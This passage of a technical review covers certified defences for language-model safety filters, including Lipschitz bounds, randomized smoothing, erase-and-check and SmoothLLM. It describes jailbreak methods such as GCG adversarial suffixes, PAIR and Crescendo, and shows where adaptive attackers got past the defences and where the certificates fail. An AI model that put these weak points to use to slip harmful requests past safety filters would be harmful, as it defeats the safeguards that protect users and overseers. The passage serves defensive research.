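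Random deletion gives stronger results but takes more computation. CERT-ED's median radius of two words on AG News covers any single character edit, since even adding or removing a space only splits one word or joins two. So CERT-ED certified at least half of the texts against one character edit, compared with 38.8% for LipsLev. But LipsLev's certificate is deterministic and takes almost no computation, which could matter for a filter that has to check every incoming message.

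### What a transformer would need

In their 2025 conference talk, Abad Rocamora and colleagues listed tokenizers, self-attention and larger models as open problems. A tokenizer runs before the model's layers, and one typo can make it split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. A certificate for character edits would need a limit on how many tokens one edit can change, and would have to multiply that limit by the constants of all later layers.

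Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, because it multiplies the inputs by each other. For example, three tokens could have the values 0, t and −t, with the score of one token for another equal to the product of their values. The first token then gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. If its value moves slightly away from 0, its output moves about (2t² + 1)/3 times as far. This factor is about 6 for t = 3 and 600 for t = 30.

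A fixed vocabulary limits the size of the input vectors, so this alone does not rule out a certificate. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses an earlier result that, when the input vectors are limited in size, the constant of self-attention grows with the square root of the text's length. For a text of 400 tokens, that is a factor of 20 per layer before accounting for the weights. The result also concerns small changes to the vectors in a sequence of fixed length. An insertion changes the length and, in a transformer that adds position information to its inputs, the vector of every later token.

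Researchers have designed attention layers that are easier to bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes one that scores two tokens by the distance between their vectors instead of by a product. Its Lipschitz constant no longer depends on the size of the inputs, but the bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. Another design, LipsFormer, scales all query, key and value vectors to the same length, and its bound can grow with the square of the number of tokens. LipsFormer also replaces layer normalization, which causes the same problem here as it does for linear bounds.

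Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, even for images, and consider the Lipschitz designs more useful for stable training than for certification. Neither their review nor the one by Luo and colleagues names a successor to LipsLev for text. LipsLev is the only example in Luo and colleagues' section on language models, and Brau and colleagues, writing in October 2026, call it a first step. In late 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still based the edit-distance certificate in their quick test on random deletion.

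## Certifying a language model's detector of harmful prompts

Interval bounds, linear bounds and Lipschitz constants do not scale to chatbots, so certificates for large language models rely on randomized smoothing. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, January 2025, since revised) certifies that a detector will still flag a harmful prompt after someone changes a few of the prompt's tokens. The most capable model in the paper's experiments is GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model from 2024.

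### Turning an answer into a label

Smoothing counts votes for a label, but a chatbot writes free text. If every distinct answer were its own label, two refusals in different words would split the vote. Chen and colleagues describe three yes-or-no questions that can supply the labels instead: whether a detector in front of the chatbot flags the prompt, whether the chatbot's answer starts with "Sure" (the opening that many automated attacks are designed to produce), and whether a judge rates the answer as safe. The judge is the most general option because it could also check code or mathematics.

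*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to certify LLaVA 1.6, an open model that takes an image and a text prompt. The attacker may alter the image but not the text. The method makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and collects the model's answer to the same harmful request for every copy. The judge, a second language model called Gemma 2, labels each answer harmful or harmless. With two labels, the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved for image classifiers applies without change. The same approach works for a robot with a fixed list of commands, and for open questions if the judge groups answers that mean the same thing.

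A judge makes mistakes, so Seferis and colleagues correct for them. If a share p of the answers is harmless and the judge errs at rate e, it labels a share

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

as harmless, which gives p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e). With q = 0.8 and e = 0.1, p is 0.875. If e is unknown but below one half, and q is above one half, then p is at least q, so the uncorrected figure is safe to use.

The correction assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions. Suppose instead that it never mislabels a harmless answer but misses 30% of the harmful ones. If 40% of the answers are harmless, the judge labels 40% + 18% = 58% as harmless, and the method certifies a harmless majority even though most answers are harmful. The certificate is still valid for the judge's label, but not for the answers themselves. Even with a perfect judge, nearly half of the answers could be harmful when the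 majority is harmless.

Seferis and colleagues also worked out how much radius one loses by drawing fewer copies. When most scores are high, n copies give on average a fraction of about

1 − 1.64 × z / √n

of the radius that unlimited copies would give, where z is 3.29 at their error rate of 0.001. This comes to 0.46 for 100 copies and 0.95 for 10,000, so 100 copies should give about half the radius of 10,000. The experiments agreed. On four A100 graphics cards, 50 copies took about 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38. For images, then, a rough certificate is affordable. Certificates for changed tokens need scores much closer to 1, so they benefit far less from this saving.

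### The worst detector with a given score

Let the score s be the probability that the detector flags a noisy copy of the original prompt x. Chen and colleagues ask how low the score could fall on an altered prompt x′ if s is all we know about the detector. They look for the least favourable detector with that score. It must flag copies with a total probability of s under x, and its score on x′ is lowest if those copies rarely arise from x′. For each copy z, one therefore computes the ratio

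P(z | x′) / P(z | x),

sorts the copies from the lowest ratio to the highest, and flags them in that order until their probability under x adds up to s. If the last copy would exceed s, the detector flags only a fraction of it. The probability of the flagged copies under x′ is the worst possible score.

This is a knapsack problem in which each copy has weight P(z | x) and value P(z | x′), and the aim is to fill the knapsack exactly, with the lowest total value. Statisticians know the sorting rule as the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. The prompt is certified if the worst score is at least t, the threshold for flagging a prompt.

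The bound is tight because the sorting procedure constructs a detector that reaches it, so only more information about the detector could improve it. Chen and colleagues suggest using scores from several reference prompts, which would turn the knapsack into a linear program, but they have no fast way to solve it. For a detector that outputs only yes or no, a version without fractions can give a slightly better bound. That version is impractical because there are too many possible copies, so all the experiments use the fractional version.

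### Masking tokens

Suppose the noise masks each token independently with probability b and the attacker changes d tokens. A copy of x that still shows one of the changed positions cannot come from x′, so its ratio is 0. These copies have a total probability of 1 − b^d. In the remaining copies all the changed positions are masked, so they are equally likely under both prompts and their ratio is 1. The worst detector first flags the copies with ratio 0, which contribute nothing to its score on x′. Only what is left of s counts:

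worst score = s − (1 − b^d), or zero if this is negative.

This is the overlap argument with D = 1 − b^d, so for masking the knapsack gives the same bound as the simpler method and shows that no better bound can be derived from one score alone.

RanMASK hides up to 95% of the words, whereas Chen and colleagues mask only 10% in their main experiments. Their detector therefore receives nearly the whole prompt, but a changed token also stays visible in almost every copy. With b = 0.1, the score must be at least 0.9 + t to certify one changed token, 0.99 + t for two and 0.999 + t for three. The requirement is much looser for images, where a score of 0.6 already gives a positive radius with Gaussian noise and a majority vote.

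The formula is also why the experiments certify a detector and not the chatbot's answer. Even if the score is perfect before the attack, the guaranteed score afterward is at most b^d, which is 0.1 for one changed token and 0.01 for two. A system can block a prompt if one noisy copy in a hundred looks harmful, but a guarantee that the chatbot answers safely at least 1% of the time is worthless. For "Sure", Chen and colleagues would require a score of 1 − 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, that is about 0.99998, far more than masking can guarantee.

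### Replacing tokens at random

The noise can replace a token with a different token chosen at random, instead of a mask. Each of the V − 1 other tokens then appears with probability b / (V − 1). Any prompt can become any text of the same length, so no ratio is 0.

In this example, the vocabulary has five words, b = 0.4 and one word is changed, so each replacement has probability 0.1. The table shows how to fill the knapsack for a score of 0.95.

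| Word shown at the changed position | Probability under x | Probability under x′ | Ratio | Share flagged | Added to the worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original word | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/6 | all | 0.1 |
| one of the three other words | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | all | 0.3 |
| the attacker's word | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | half | 0.3 |

The worst score is 0.7. Masking with the same b and the same score would guarantee only 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35.

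Chen and colleagues prove that random replacement is never worse than masking at the same score if b is at most 1 − 1/V. This is because one can turn masked copies into randomly replaced ones without seeing the prompt, by filling the masks with random tokens and occasionally replacing a visible token. Every detector for replaced text therefore corresponds to one for masked text, and the worst case for masking is taken over a set that includes all of these detectors.

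Random replacement has almost no advantage over masking for real vocabularies. With 50,257 tokens and b = 0.1, the attacker's token appears in only two of every million copies of the original prompt. Random replacement clearly beats masking at one changed token only if we know that the score is within about two millionths of 1, but a million unanimous votes show only that it is within 4.6 millionths, at 99% confidence. Chen and colleagues did find a case where the choice matters at b = 0.25. A score of 0.93754 certifies the detector against up to two changed tokens with random replacement but only one with masking, because masking leaves a worst-case score of 0.00004, just under their threshold of 0.000046.

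The two kinds of noise also produce different scores in practice. A mask shows where a token is missing, while a random token must be recognised as wrong before it can be corrected.

### Attacks and certificates on the same prompts

Chen and colleagues used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. In the attack experiments, an attacker who knew everything about the model and its defence could add 20 tokens to each request. The table shows how often the chatbot still refused. The four fixed defences are a filter for unnatural text, a reminder to behave responsibly, a set of example refusals and a specially tuned safety prompt. SmoothLLM alters random characters.

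| Chatbot | No defence | Four fixed defences | Random tokens | Masking | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0% | 0% | 82% | 86% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% to 2% | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 82% | 80% | 64% |

With each of the four fixed defences, Llama-3 refused in 98% to 100% of cases when the attacker had prepared the added tokens against an undefended version of the model. But an attacker with full knowledge of the defence got past all four every time.

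The figures for the randomized defences are probably far too high. Twenty tokens are enough to make a harmful request arguably harmless, for example by telling the chatbot not to answer it. Chen and colleagues found that their masking detector then labels the prompt safe. An attack that searches for weaknesses should do at least as well, but random noise makes it hard for the attack to find which changes help. Majority voting protected SAFER and RanMASK from word-swapping attacks in a similar way.

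The certificates apply to detectors, each of which is a language model instructed to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and to choose "safe" when in doubt. Before the detector sees a noisy copy of the prompt, a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually removing noise, tries to restore the original wording. As with self-denoising, the proof treats this step as part of the detector. The next table gives the average number of tokens that an attacker can replace anywhere in the prompt without getting it past the detector, at b = 0.1.

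| Detector | Masking | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Annotated ceiling | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The figures of 82% and 1.54 tokens for Llama-3 with random replacement measure different things, so they can't be read as an upper and a lower limit on its robustness. The 82% is a share of prompts at a fixed attack size of 20 added tokens. It describes a chatbot's refusals at b = 0.25, which Chen and colleagues detected by looking for stock phrases. The radius of 1.54 is a number of replaced tokens, averaged over prompts, and describes a detector at b = 0.1. Chen and colleagues say that the two figures are not directly comparable.

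A fair comparison would use the same system and perturbation set to compare the share of prompts certified with the share that survives an attack. For 20 replaced tokens, the certified share would be zero, because with masking at b = 0.1 even a perfect score certifies at most four tokens (b^5 is below the threshold). The true robustness to 20 replaced tokens could then lie anywhere between zero and the share that survives the attack.

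### A ceiling set by meaning

A certificate should not cover changes that make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues therefore define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information one must remove to get rid of the harmful meaning. An ideal detector would stop flagging the prompt at that point, so its radius is at most K − 1. They estimated K for each of the 50 prompts, and K − 1 averaged 2.12.

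By this measure, the GPT-4o detector, at 2.02, is almost as robust as it should be. However, the ceiling depends on whether the annotator thinks that half of a request still sounds harmful without the other half, and nobody repeated the annotation independently. Chen and colleagues give the example of a request that needs both a harmful action and a target, and set K = 2. If the request really needs both, removing either one should be enough to make it harmless, and K would be 1. The comparison also uses averages, so the detector may exceed the ceiling on some prompts and fall well short on others.

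In one case, even the average radius exceeded the ceiling, reaching 2.76 when GPT-4o restored the masked prompts for the Llama-3 detector. GPT-4o can guess a harmful request from its context even after the critical words are gone, so the detector continues to flag it. The ceiling doesn't apply here because this detector doesn't follow the meaning of the text. A larger radius isn't always better, because if a prompt's certified radius reaches K, the certificate proves that the detector flags at least one harmless text.

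Restoring the text well is also difficult. Vicuna and Llama-3 failed at it, often repeating their instructions or producing irrelevant text, and the certified radius was zero with either model. With GPT-4o, the radius was only 1.42 under random replacement, because the model changed too many words and often turned harmful ones into benign ones.

### A threshold of one in 22,000

All these radii depend on a flagging threshold of t = 0.000046. The system blocks a prompt if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. Chen and colleagues chose this value using harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. They drew 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt. If the detector flags none of them, the true rate of false alarms per copy is at most

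1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) = 0.000046

with 99% confidence. They used the same prompts to set the threshold and to check it, so the absence of false alarms there says little about other users' prompts.

They then recalculated the radii for other thresholds, using the Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o detectors on the same 50 prompts.

| Threshold | Masking: average radius | Random tokens: average radius |
|---|---|---|
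| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for masking follow from the formula, so they would be the same for any model. Changing one token can lower even a perfect score to 0.1, and sampling cannot establish that a score is perfect, so no prompt can be certified at a threshold of 0.1 or higher. Certifying a majority vote, which Cheng and colleagues use in their jailbreak defence, requires a masking rate above one half.

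The row for 0.01 may be the most useful in practice. At that threshold, masking can certify at most one token, so an average of 0.89 means that 89% of the cases are certified against any single replacement. The system would block a prompt if one copy in a hundred looks harmful, a rate that is much easier to measure than one in 22,000.

For every radius in the main results, Chen and colleagues drew a million copies per prompt and used a 99% confidence bound on the score. The next table shows what masking at b = 0.1 requires, even if every copy is flagged.

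| Changed tokens | Score needed | Unanimous copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900046 | about 44 |
| 2 | 0.990046 | about 460 |
| 3 | 0.999046 | about 4,800 |
| 4 | 0.999946 | about 85,000 |
| 5 | above 1 | impossible |

Certifying each additional token requires at least ten times as many copies. Reducing the number of copies from a million to 100,000 left the average radii unchanged, but reducing it to 10,000 lowered the average masking radius from 1.64 to 1.39. This drop of 0.25 suggests that about a quarter of the cases had nearly unanimous votes and went from four certified tokens to three. If so, the radii vary widely around the average of 1.64, and many prompts are certified for only one token or none.

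Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics cards. The confidence level applies to each prompt separately, so the expected number of false certificates among 50 prompts is up to 0.5.

Using the detector raises a similar problem, because the certificate guarantees only that an altered prompt's score is at least 0.000046. If an attacker pushes the score down to that level, a system that draws 1,000 copies will get no harmful votes 95% of the time and let the prompt through. To miss such a prompt only 1% of the time, the system would need to draw 100,000 copies of every incoming prompt. Most altered prompts inside the radius will have higher scores and need fewer copies, but guaranteeing the 1% miss rate for all of them requires 100,000.

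### Longer prompts and added text

AdvBench requests are short, so Chen and colleagues repeated each one up to five times to certify the Llama-3 detector on longer prompts.

| Times the request appears | Masking, b = 0.1 | Masking, b = 0.25 | Random tokens, b = 0.1 | Random tokens, b = 0.25 | Annotated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.06 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 3.22 | 3.26 | 5.24 |
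| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 3.82 | 5.34 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 3.94 | 6.62 | 14.60 |

Repeating the request helps at first, because the detector can recognise it if one copy survives the noise. The radii then level off near four for b = 0.1 and near seven for b = 0.25. These are the largest values that masking can prove at this threshold, since b^d must stay above t. More noise raises the limit but makes short prompts harder to read, so the best b depends on the prompt's length.

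Chen and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the annotated ceiling to the noise, which treats all tokens alike and may hide the ones that reveal harmful intent. They use this idea to derive a second ceiling. The noise hides all K critical tokens with probability b^K, and a detector that judges prompts by their meaning should then flag nothing, so its score is at most 1 − b^K. For random replacement at b = 0.25, this limits the average radius to 2.10 for a single request and 7.96 for a request repeated five times.

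But as the request is repeated, the noise becomes less likely to hit all the critical tokens, and the highest possible score moves closer to 1. The gap widens mainly because of the threshold. If t were close to 0, the masking formula would give a radius of K − 1 at every length, the same as the annotated ceiling. Repeated requests are also an easy kind of long prompt, since a long natural prompt may state its harmful purpose only once.

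For attacks that add text at the end, Chen and colleagues instead left the first ten tokens of the prompt untouched, added 20 copies of a padding string at the end, and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. At b = 0.25, the average radius was 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for random replacement. These radii count replacements inside the noisy region, not the length of added text, and they assume that the attacker leaves the first ten tokens unchanged. At b = 1, the radius becomes infinite because the detector gets no information from the prompt beyond those ten tokens. None of the certificates covers insertions or deletions in general.

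### Joint changes to text and images

A harmless caption and a harmless picture can be offensive together. A detector for such combinations has to read both, and an attacker can alter both. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) extends the knapsack bound to this case. The method randomly alters tokens in the text and adds Gaussian noise to the image.

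Certifying a detector separately against text changes and image changes does not certify it against both at once. Suppose the score is 0.995 and the noise masks each token with probability 0.25. If the attacker changes one token and leaves the image alone, the worst score is 0.995 − 0.75 = 0.245. If the attacker leaves the text alone and moves the image by one standard deviation of the noise, the worst score is 0.942. With a threshold of 0.22, the detector is certified against either change alone. If the attacker makes both changes, the score can fall to 0.214, which lets the prompt through.

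The joint certificate multiplies the text's ratio by the image's ratio and sorts the copies by the product. Gaussian noise in the image makes this easier than the text problem alone. With text alone, many copies share exactly the same ratio, so the detector may have to flag a fraction of a group. The image noise spreads the ratios out continuously, so there is always one exact cut-off, which a computer can find by repeated halving.

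The joint calculation also gives a higher bound than applying the two bounds in sequence. Applying the image bound to the 0.245 left after the text change is valid, but gives a worst score of only 0.045. The joint bound is higher, at 0.214, because it uses the fact that all of the remaining score comes from copies in which the changed token is hidden.

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier for images with text. They used the public Hateful Memes dataset, selecting 400 examples that the classifier labelled unsafe only when given the picture and text together. The table gives averages over 100 examples for which at least one method produced a non-trivial certificate, so it describes the favourable cases. The attacker adds tokens at the end of the text, and the image radius is the ordinary distance between pixel values.

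| Certificate | Image radius | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76, with one added token | 3.07 |

Covering both text and image changes weakens the certificate only a little here. The reduction is larger if the attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the text, where the average limit falls from 1.02 tokens for text alone to 0.33 for the joint certificate. Allowing a larger change to the text also reduces the image change that can be certified, and vice versa. With three added tokens and an image change of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% at the lower noise level and 36% at the higher one. With five or more added tokens, almost nothing was certified.

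Few inputs need this kind of certificate. In MM-SafetyBench, a broader benchmark, only 7.5% of 1,680 examples were unsafe only when the text and image were combined. For those examples, the limits averaged 3.62 tokens for the text and a radius of 3.37 for the image, close to the results on memes.

Certifying one example with 10,000 copies took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics card, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Running the classifier takes nearly all of that time. A faster version that certifies a single combination of limits took 44 seconds, but its average radii were smaller.

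Delattre and colleagues block a prompt when the share of unsafe votes reaches 0.000046, a threshold that Chen and colleagues had calibrated for another system and for text prompts. An attack on 20 examples raised the figure for safe labels to about 74% at the certified limits, and to 90% with four more tokens. The paper defines this figure as a share of trials, but its argument makes sense only if it is the share of noisy copies that the classifier labels safe. On that reading, a majority vote would have let the typical attacked example through, and the system still blocks it only because a tiny share of unsafe votes is enough. The attack used 1,000 copies per estimate, too few to tell whether the unsafe share had dropped below the threshold, so its failure to break the certificate is weak evidence that the certificate holds.

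### Certificates for newer models

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a smoothing defence that has a theoretical guarantee and can protect closed models without access to their internals. Published certificates still lag well behind the models in use.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to certify whole conversations, in which the attacker writes several messages and can react to the answers. If every turn is safe with probability at least p, then k turns are all safe with probability at least p^k. At p = 0.95, the lower bound is about 60% for ten turns and 36% for twenty. They tested six models in August 2026, and the newest closed ones were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

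To improve on this, they assume that from every safe state, and against every permitted attacker, the conversation stays safe and keeps most of its safety margin with probability at least β. This gives a guarantee of β^k, which they describe as better than p^k when β is greater than p. But β can't be greater than p if both are true worst-case values, because any conversation that stays safe and keeps its margin has also stayed safe. An apparent gain can only come from estimating the two numbers differently.

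Liu, Chong and colleagues estimate β by sampling conversations, which cannot establish what happens in the worst one. Their stricter condition for deriving β mathematically often gives zero in practice. The formal guarantee also covers only small edits to given messages, five characters in the main experiments. It does not cover Crescendo, an attack that leads a chatbot towards a harmful answer over several ordinary-looking messages, although the researchers use it to check the bounds.

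No published certificates appear to exist for the frontier models of late 2026. One obstacle is the amount of computation, since the procedure of Chen and colleagues would run the model on a million noisy copies of every prompt. Using a more capable model would not by itself increase the certified radii much. With masking at b = 0.1 and the same threshold, even a detector that never makes a mistake could be certified for at most four changed tokens.

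## SmoothLLM and erase-and-check: guarantees against adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request so that a chatbot answers it instead of refusing. The suffix is often gibberish, and programs such as GCG search for one automatically. The certificates in the previous section cover only a few replaced tokens, whereas GCG typically adds about 20. Two defences from 2023 have guarantees for suffixes of that length. Erase-and-check covers every suffix up to a chosen length, while SmoothLLM covers only suffixes that stop working when enough of their characters change.

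### Removing tokens from the end

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built erase-and-check around a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or harmless. When they ran GCG against one of their filters alone, 12 added tokens were enough to get every harmful request past it. Erase-and-check therefore also runs the filter on the prompt with its last token removed, then its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags the prompt or any shortened version, the system blocks the prompt.

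The proof takes two lines. Let P be a harmful request and S a suffix of j tokens, with j no larger than d.

1. Removing the last j tokens of P + S leaves P, so P is one of the texts that the filter checks.
2. If the filter flags P, erase-and-check therefore blocks P + S.

It doesn't matter how the attacker found S or how the filter reacts to gibberish. If the filter's answers are partly random, as a chatbot's are, the same argument applies to probabilities. For any set of harmful requests,

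share blocked with any suffix of up to d tokens ≥ share of bare requests that the filter flags.

The right-hand side is the certified rate, and one can measure it without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters, the first of which was Llama 2, an open chatbot from 2023, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. For the second filter, they trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on 400 of these requests and 400 harmless prompts. It flagged all 120 remaining requests, for a certified rate of 100%.

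With 120 requests, a perfect result is compatible with a true rate as low as 97.5%, at 95% confidence. The test requests also come from the same collection as the training requests and resemble them in style. If the filter misses a differently worded request, the theorem gives no guarantee for that request, with or without a suffix.

### False alarms and longer attacks

The certified rate means little without the share of harmless prompts that get through, since a filter that flags everything would have a certified rate of 100%. Each shortened version the filter checks adds another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags one harmless text in a thousand, independently each time, 98% of harmless prompts pass with 21 checks, but only 59% pass with 531.

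To avoid flagging harmless prompts, Kumar and colleagues told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a text is unclear or too short, because many shortened versions are fragments. They trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts to accept them. With d up to 30, DistilBERT passed more than 98% of harmless prompts. For Llama 2, they report 94% in one place and more than 97% in another.

These tests were fairly easy. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, which ask about topics such as solar energy or the life of Marie Curie, and cutting such a question short rarely makes it sound dangerous. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" is harder, because removing "shelter" leaves a request that the filter should flag. Users who write about security, medicine or crime would probably see more false alarms than these tests produced.

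An attacker can also put the added tokens somewhere other than the end. Kumar and colleagues extend the method to two such cases, insertion and infusion. The proof stays the same because one of the shortened versions is still the original request, but the number of versions changes. The last column of the table gives that number for a 16-token request with 20 added tokens (n = 36 prompt tokens, d = 20).

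| Version | What the attacker may add | Growth in the number of checks | Shortened versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | up to d tokens at the end | d | 20 |
| Insertion | one block of up to d tokens, anywhere | n × d | 530 |
| Infusion | up to d separate tokens, anywhere | n^d | about 55 billion |

The certified rates are 92% and 100% in all three cases, whatever the value of d. A stronger guarantee takes more time and causes more false alarms. With DistilBERT on one A100 graphics card, the insertion version with d = 30 passed 98.3% of harmless prompts and took 0.3 seconds per prompt. The infusion version took 4.6 seconds with d = 4 and 28 seconds with d = 6. Llama 2 is much slower, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to d = 12 for insertion and d = 3 for infusion. If the attacker may insert k separate blocks, the number of checks grows as (n × d)^k.

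### Why one flagged version is enough

The smoothing certificates in earlier sections mostly rely on a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues analysed the same rule for prompt filtering, where the system blocks a prompt only if the filter flags most of its shortened versions. An attacker could get past this vote with a suffix long enough to leave adversarial tokens in half of those versions. The vote can therefore certify a suffix of at most d/2 tokens, and fewer if the filter stops recognising the bare request once its own last words are missing. With d = 20, the limit is 10 tokens, while erase-and-check covers all 20.

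Erase-and-check does not need a majority vote because, like the malware classifier and the detectors in earlier sections, it only has to stop harmful inputs from passing as harmless. It therefore flags an input if the filter flags even one version. It can also check every version instead of a sample, so its certificate has no sampling error if the filter is deterministic.

Kumar and colleagues also tried faster variants that lack the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened versions and still caught more than 90% of GCG prompts, in less than 0.03 seconds each. For a 20-token suffix, such a sample contains the request without any of the suffix only about 30% of the time, so the filter must have recognised many requests with part of the suffix still attached. An attacker who knew about the sampling could look for a suffix that misleads the filter unless every token of it is removed.

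None of the versions of erase-and-check covers changes to the request itself. If the attacker replaces one word of P with a synonym, erasing words cannot restore the original, so detection depends on whether the filter classifies the reworded request as harmful. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

### SmoothLLM's vote over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on a different property of suffixes, their fragility. GCG tunes a suffix so precisely that changing a few characters usually ruins it. When Robey and colleagues changed 10% of the characters in GCG suffixes, the attacks' success rate fell from 98% against Vicuna and about 50% against Llama 2 to below 1% for some kinds of change.

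A defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it is, so SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. It makes N copies and changes a share q of the characters in each, by replacing randomly chosen characters, replacing a run of neighbouring ones, or inserting new ones. The chatbot answers every copy, and a checking program decides which answers comply with a harmful request. If more than half do, SmoothLLM returns one of those answers. Otherwise it returns one of the others, which for a harmful request is normally a refusal.

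The guarantee depends on an assumption that Robey and colleagues call k-instability and describe as a simplification. A suffix is k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters differ from the original, and works whenever fewer do. Let α be the chance that the attack fails on one altered copy. The copies are independent, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the defence succeeds with probability

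sum over t from N/2 to N of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t).

The sum starts at N/2, rounded up if N is odd, so when N is even, a tie counts as a success for the defence.

| Chance α that one copy stops the attack | Defence succeeds, N = 10 | Defence succeeds, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 62.3% | 58.8% |
| 0.3 | 15.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

With enough copies, the vote is nearly certain to stop the attack if a single copy usually stops it, and nearly certain to fail if a single copy usually lets it through.

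The assumption also determines α. Take a prompt of m characters whose last m_S characters are the suffix, and suppose the noise replaces M randomly chosen characters. Ignoring the small chance that a character is replaced by itself, α is the probability that at least k of the M replacements land in the suffix:

α = sum over i from k to M of C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

(The preprint of *SmoothLLM* has C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i). Taken literally, that would keep α below 0.00003 in the example that follows, so it is presumably a misprint.)

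For Llama 2, Robey and colleagues' attacked prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. At q = 10%, the noise replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If the suffix is 8-unstable, α is 0.78 and ten copies stop the attack 99% of the time. If it is 10-unstable, α is 0.39 and they stop it about 34% of the time. If the attack still works after 16 changes, the guaranteed probability of stopping it is zero. The guarantee depends heavily on k, which is a property of the attacker's suffix, not the defence.

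### Results of the early tests

With random replacements and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even with two copies and q = 10%, the rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent text. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

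The altered prompts also make the chatbot worse at ordinary tasks. With 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Robey and colleagues suggest avoiding this loss by returning the answer to the unaltered prompt unless all N copies produce a harmful answer. As they describe it, this rule would undo the defense, because when a suffix works on the original prompt but fails on the copies, the system would return the harmful answer to the original. They report that robustness hardly changed, so the rule they tested was probably different.

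In their preprint, Robey, Wong and colleagues claimed the best results so far against four attacks. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (2025), they claim only "improved robustness".

### A guarantee for fragile attacks only

The certificates in earlier sections cover the whole perturbation set, and their conditions concern the defender's own model, so the defender can test them. The same is true of erase-and-check. If its filter flags a request without a suffix, erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag the same request with any suffix of up to d tokens.

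SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only if the attack suffix is k-unstable, and an attacker is free to use a suffix that is more resistant to changes. A defender cannot check whether an incoming prompt meets this condition, because that would require testing every altered version of a suffix whose position is unknown.

Taken literally, k-instability hardly ever holds, because it requires the attack to fail for every string of the same length that differs from S in at least k places. If GCG finds two working suffixes of equal length for the same request, and they differ in k or more places, neither is k-unstable, because each is an altered version of the other that still works. The binomial formula needs only that randomly altered copies usually fail, but researchers have to establish this by experiment for particular suffixes too.

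Robey and colleagues tested whether an attacker could adapt to SmoothLLM. They ran GCG against a substitute that adds noise to tokens, which lets the attack use gradients, and then tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM itself. These suffixes were no more successful than ordinary ones. But the stronger attack in the previous section got past SmoothLLM in about a third of cases, so suffixes that survive random character changes exist, and an attacker can search for them.

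Random character replacement can also support a certificate that assumes nothing about the attack, using the knapsack bound from the previous section. However, ten copies are far too few to certify a majority vote against even one changed character.

### Allowing some altered copies to succeed

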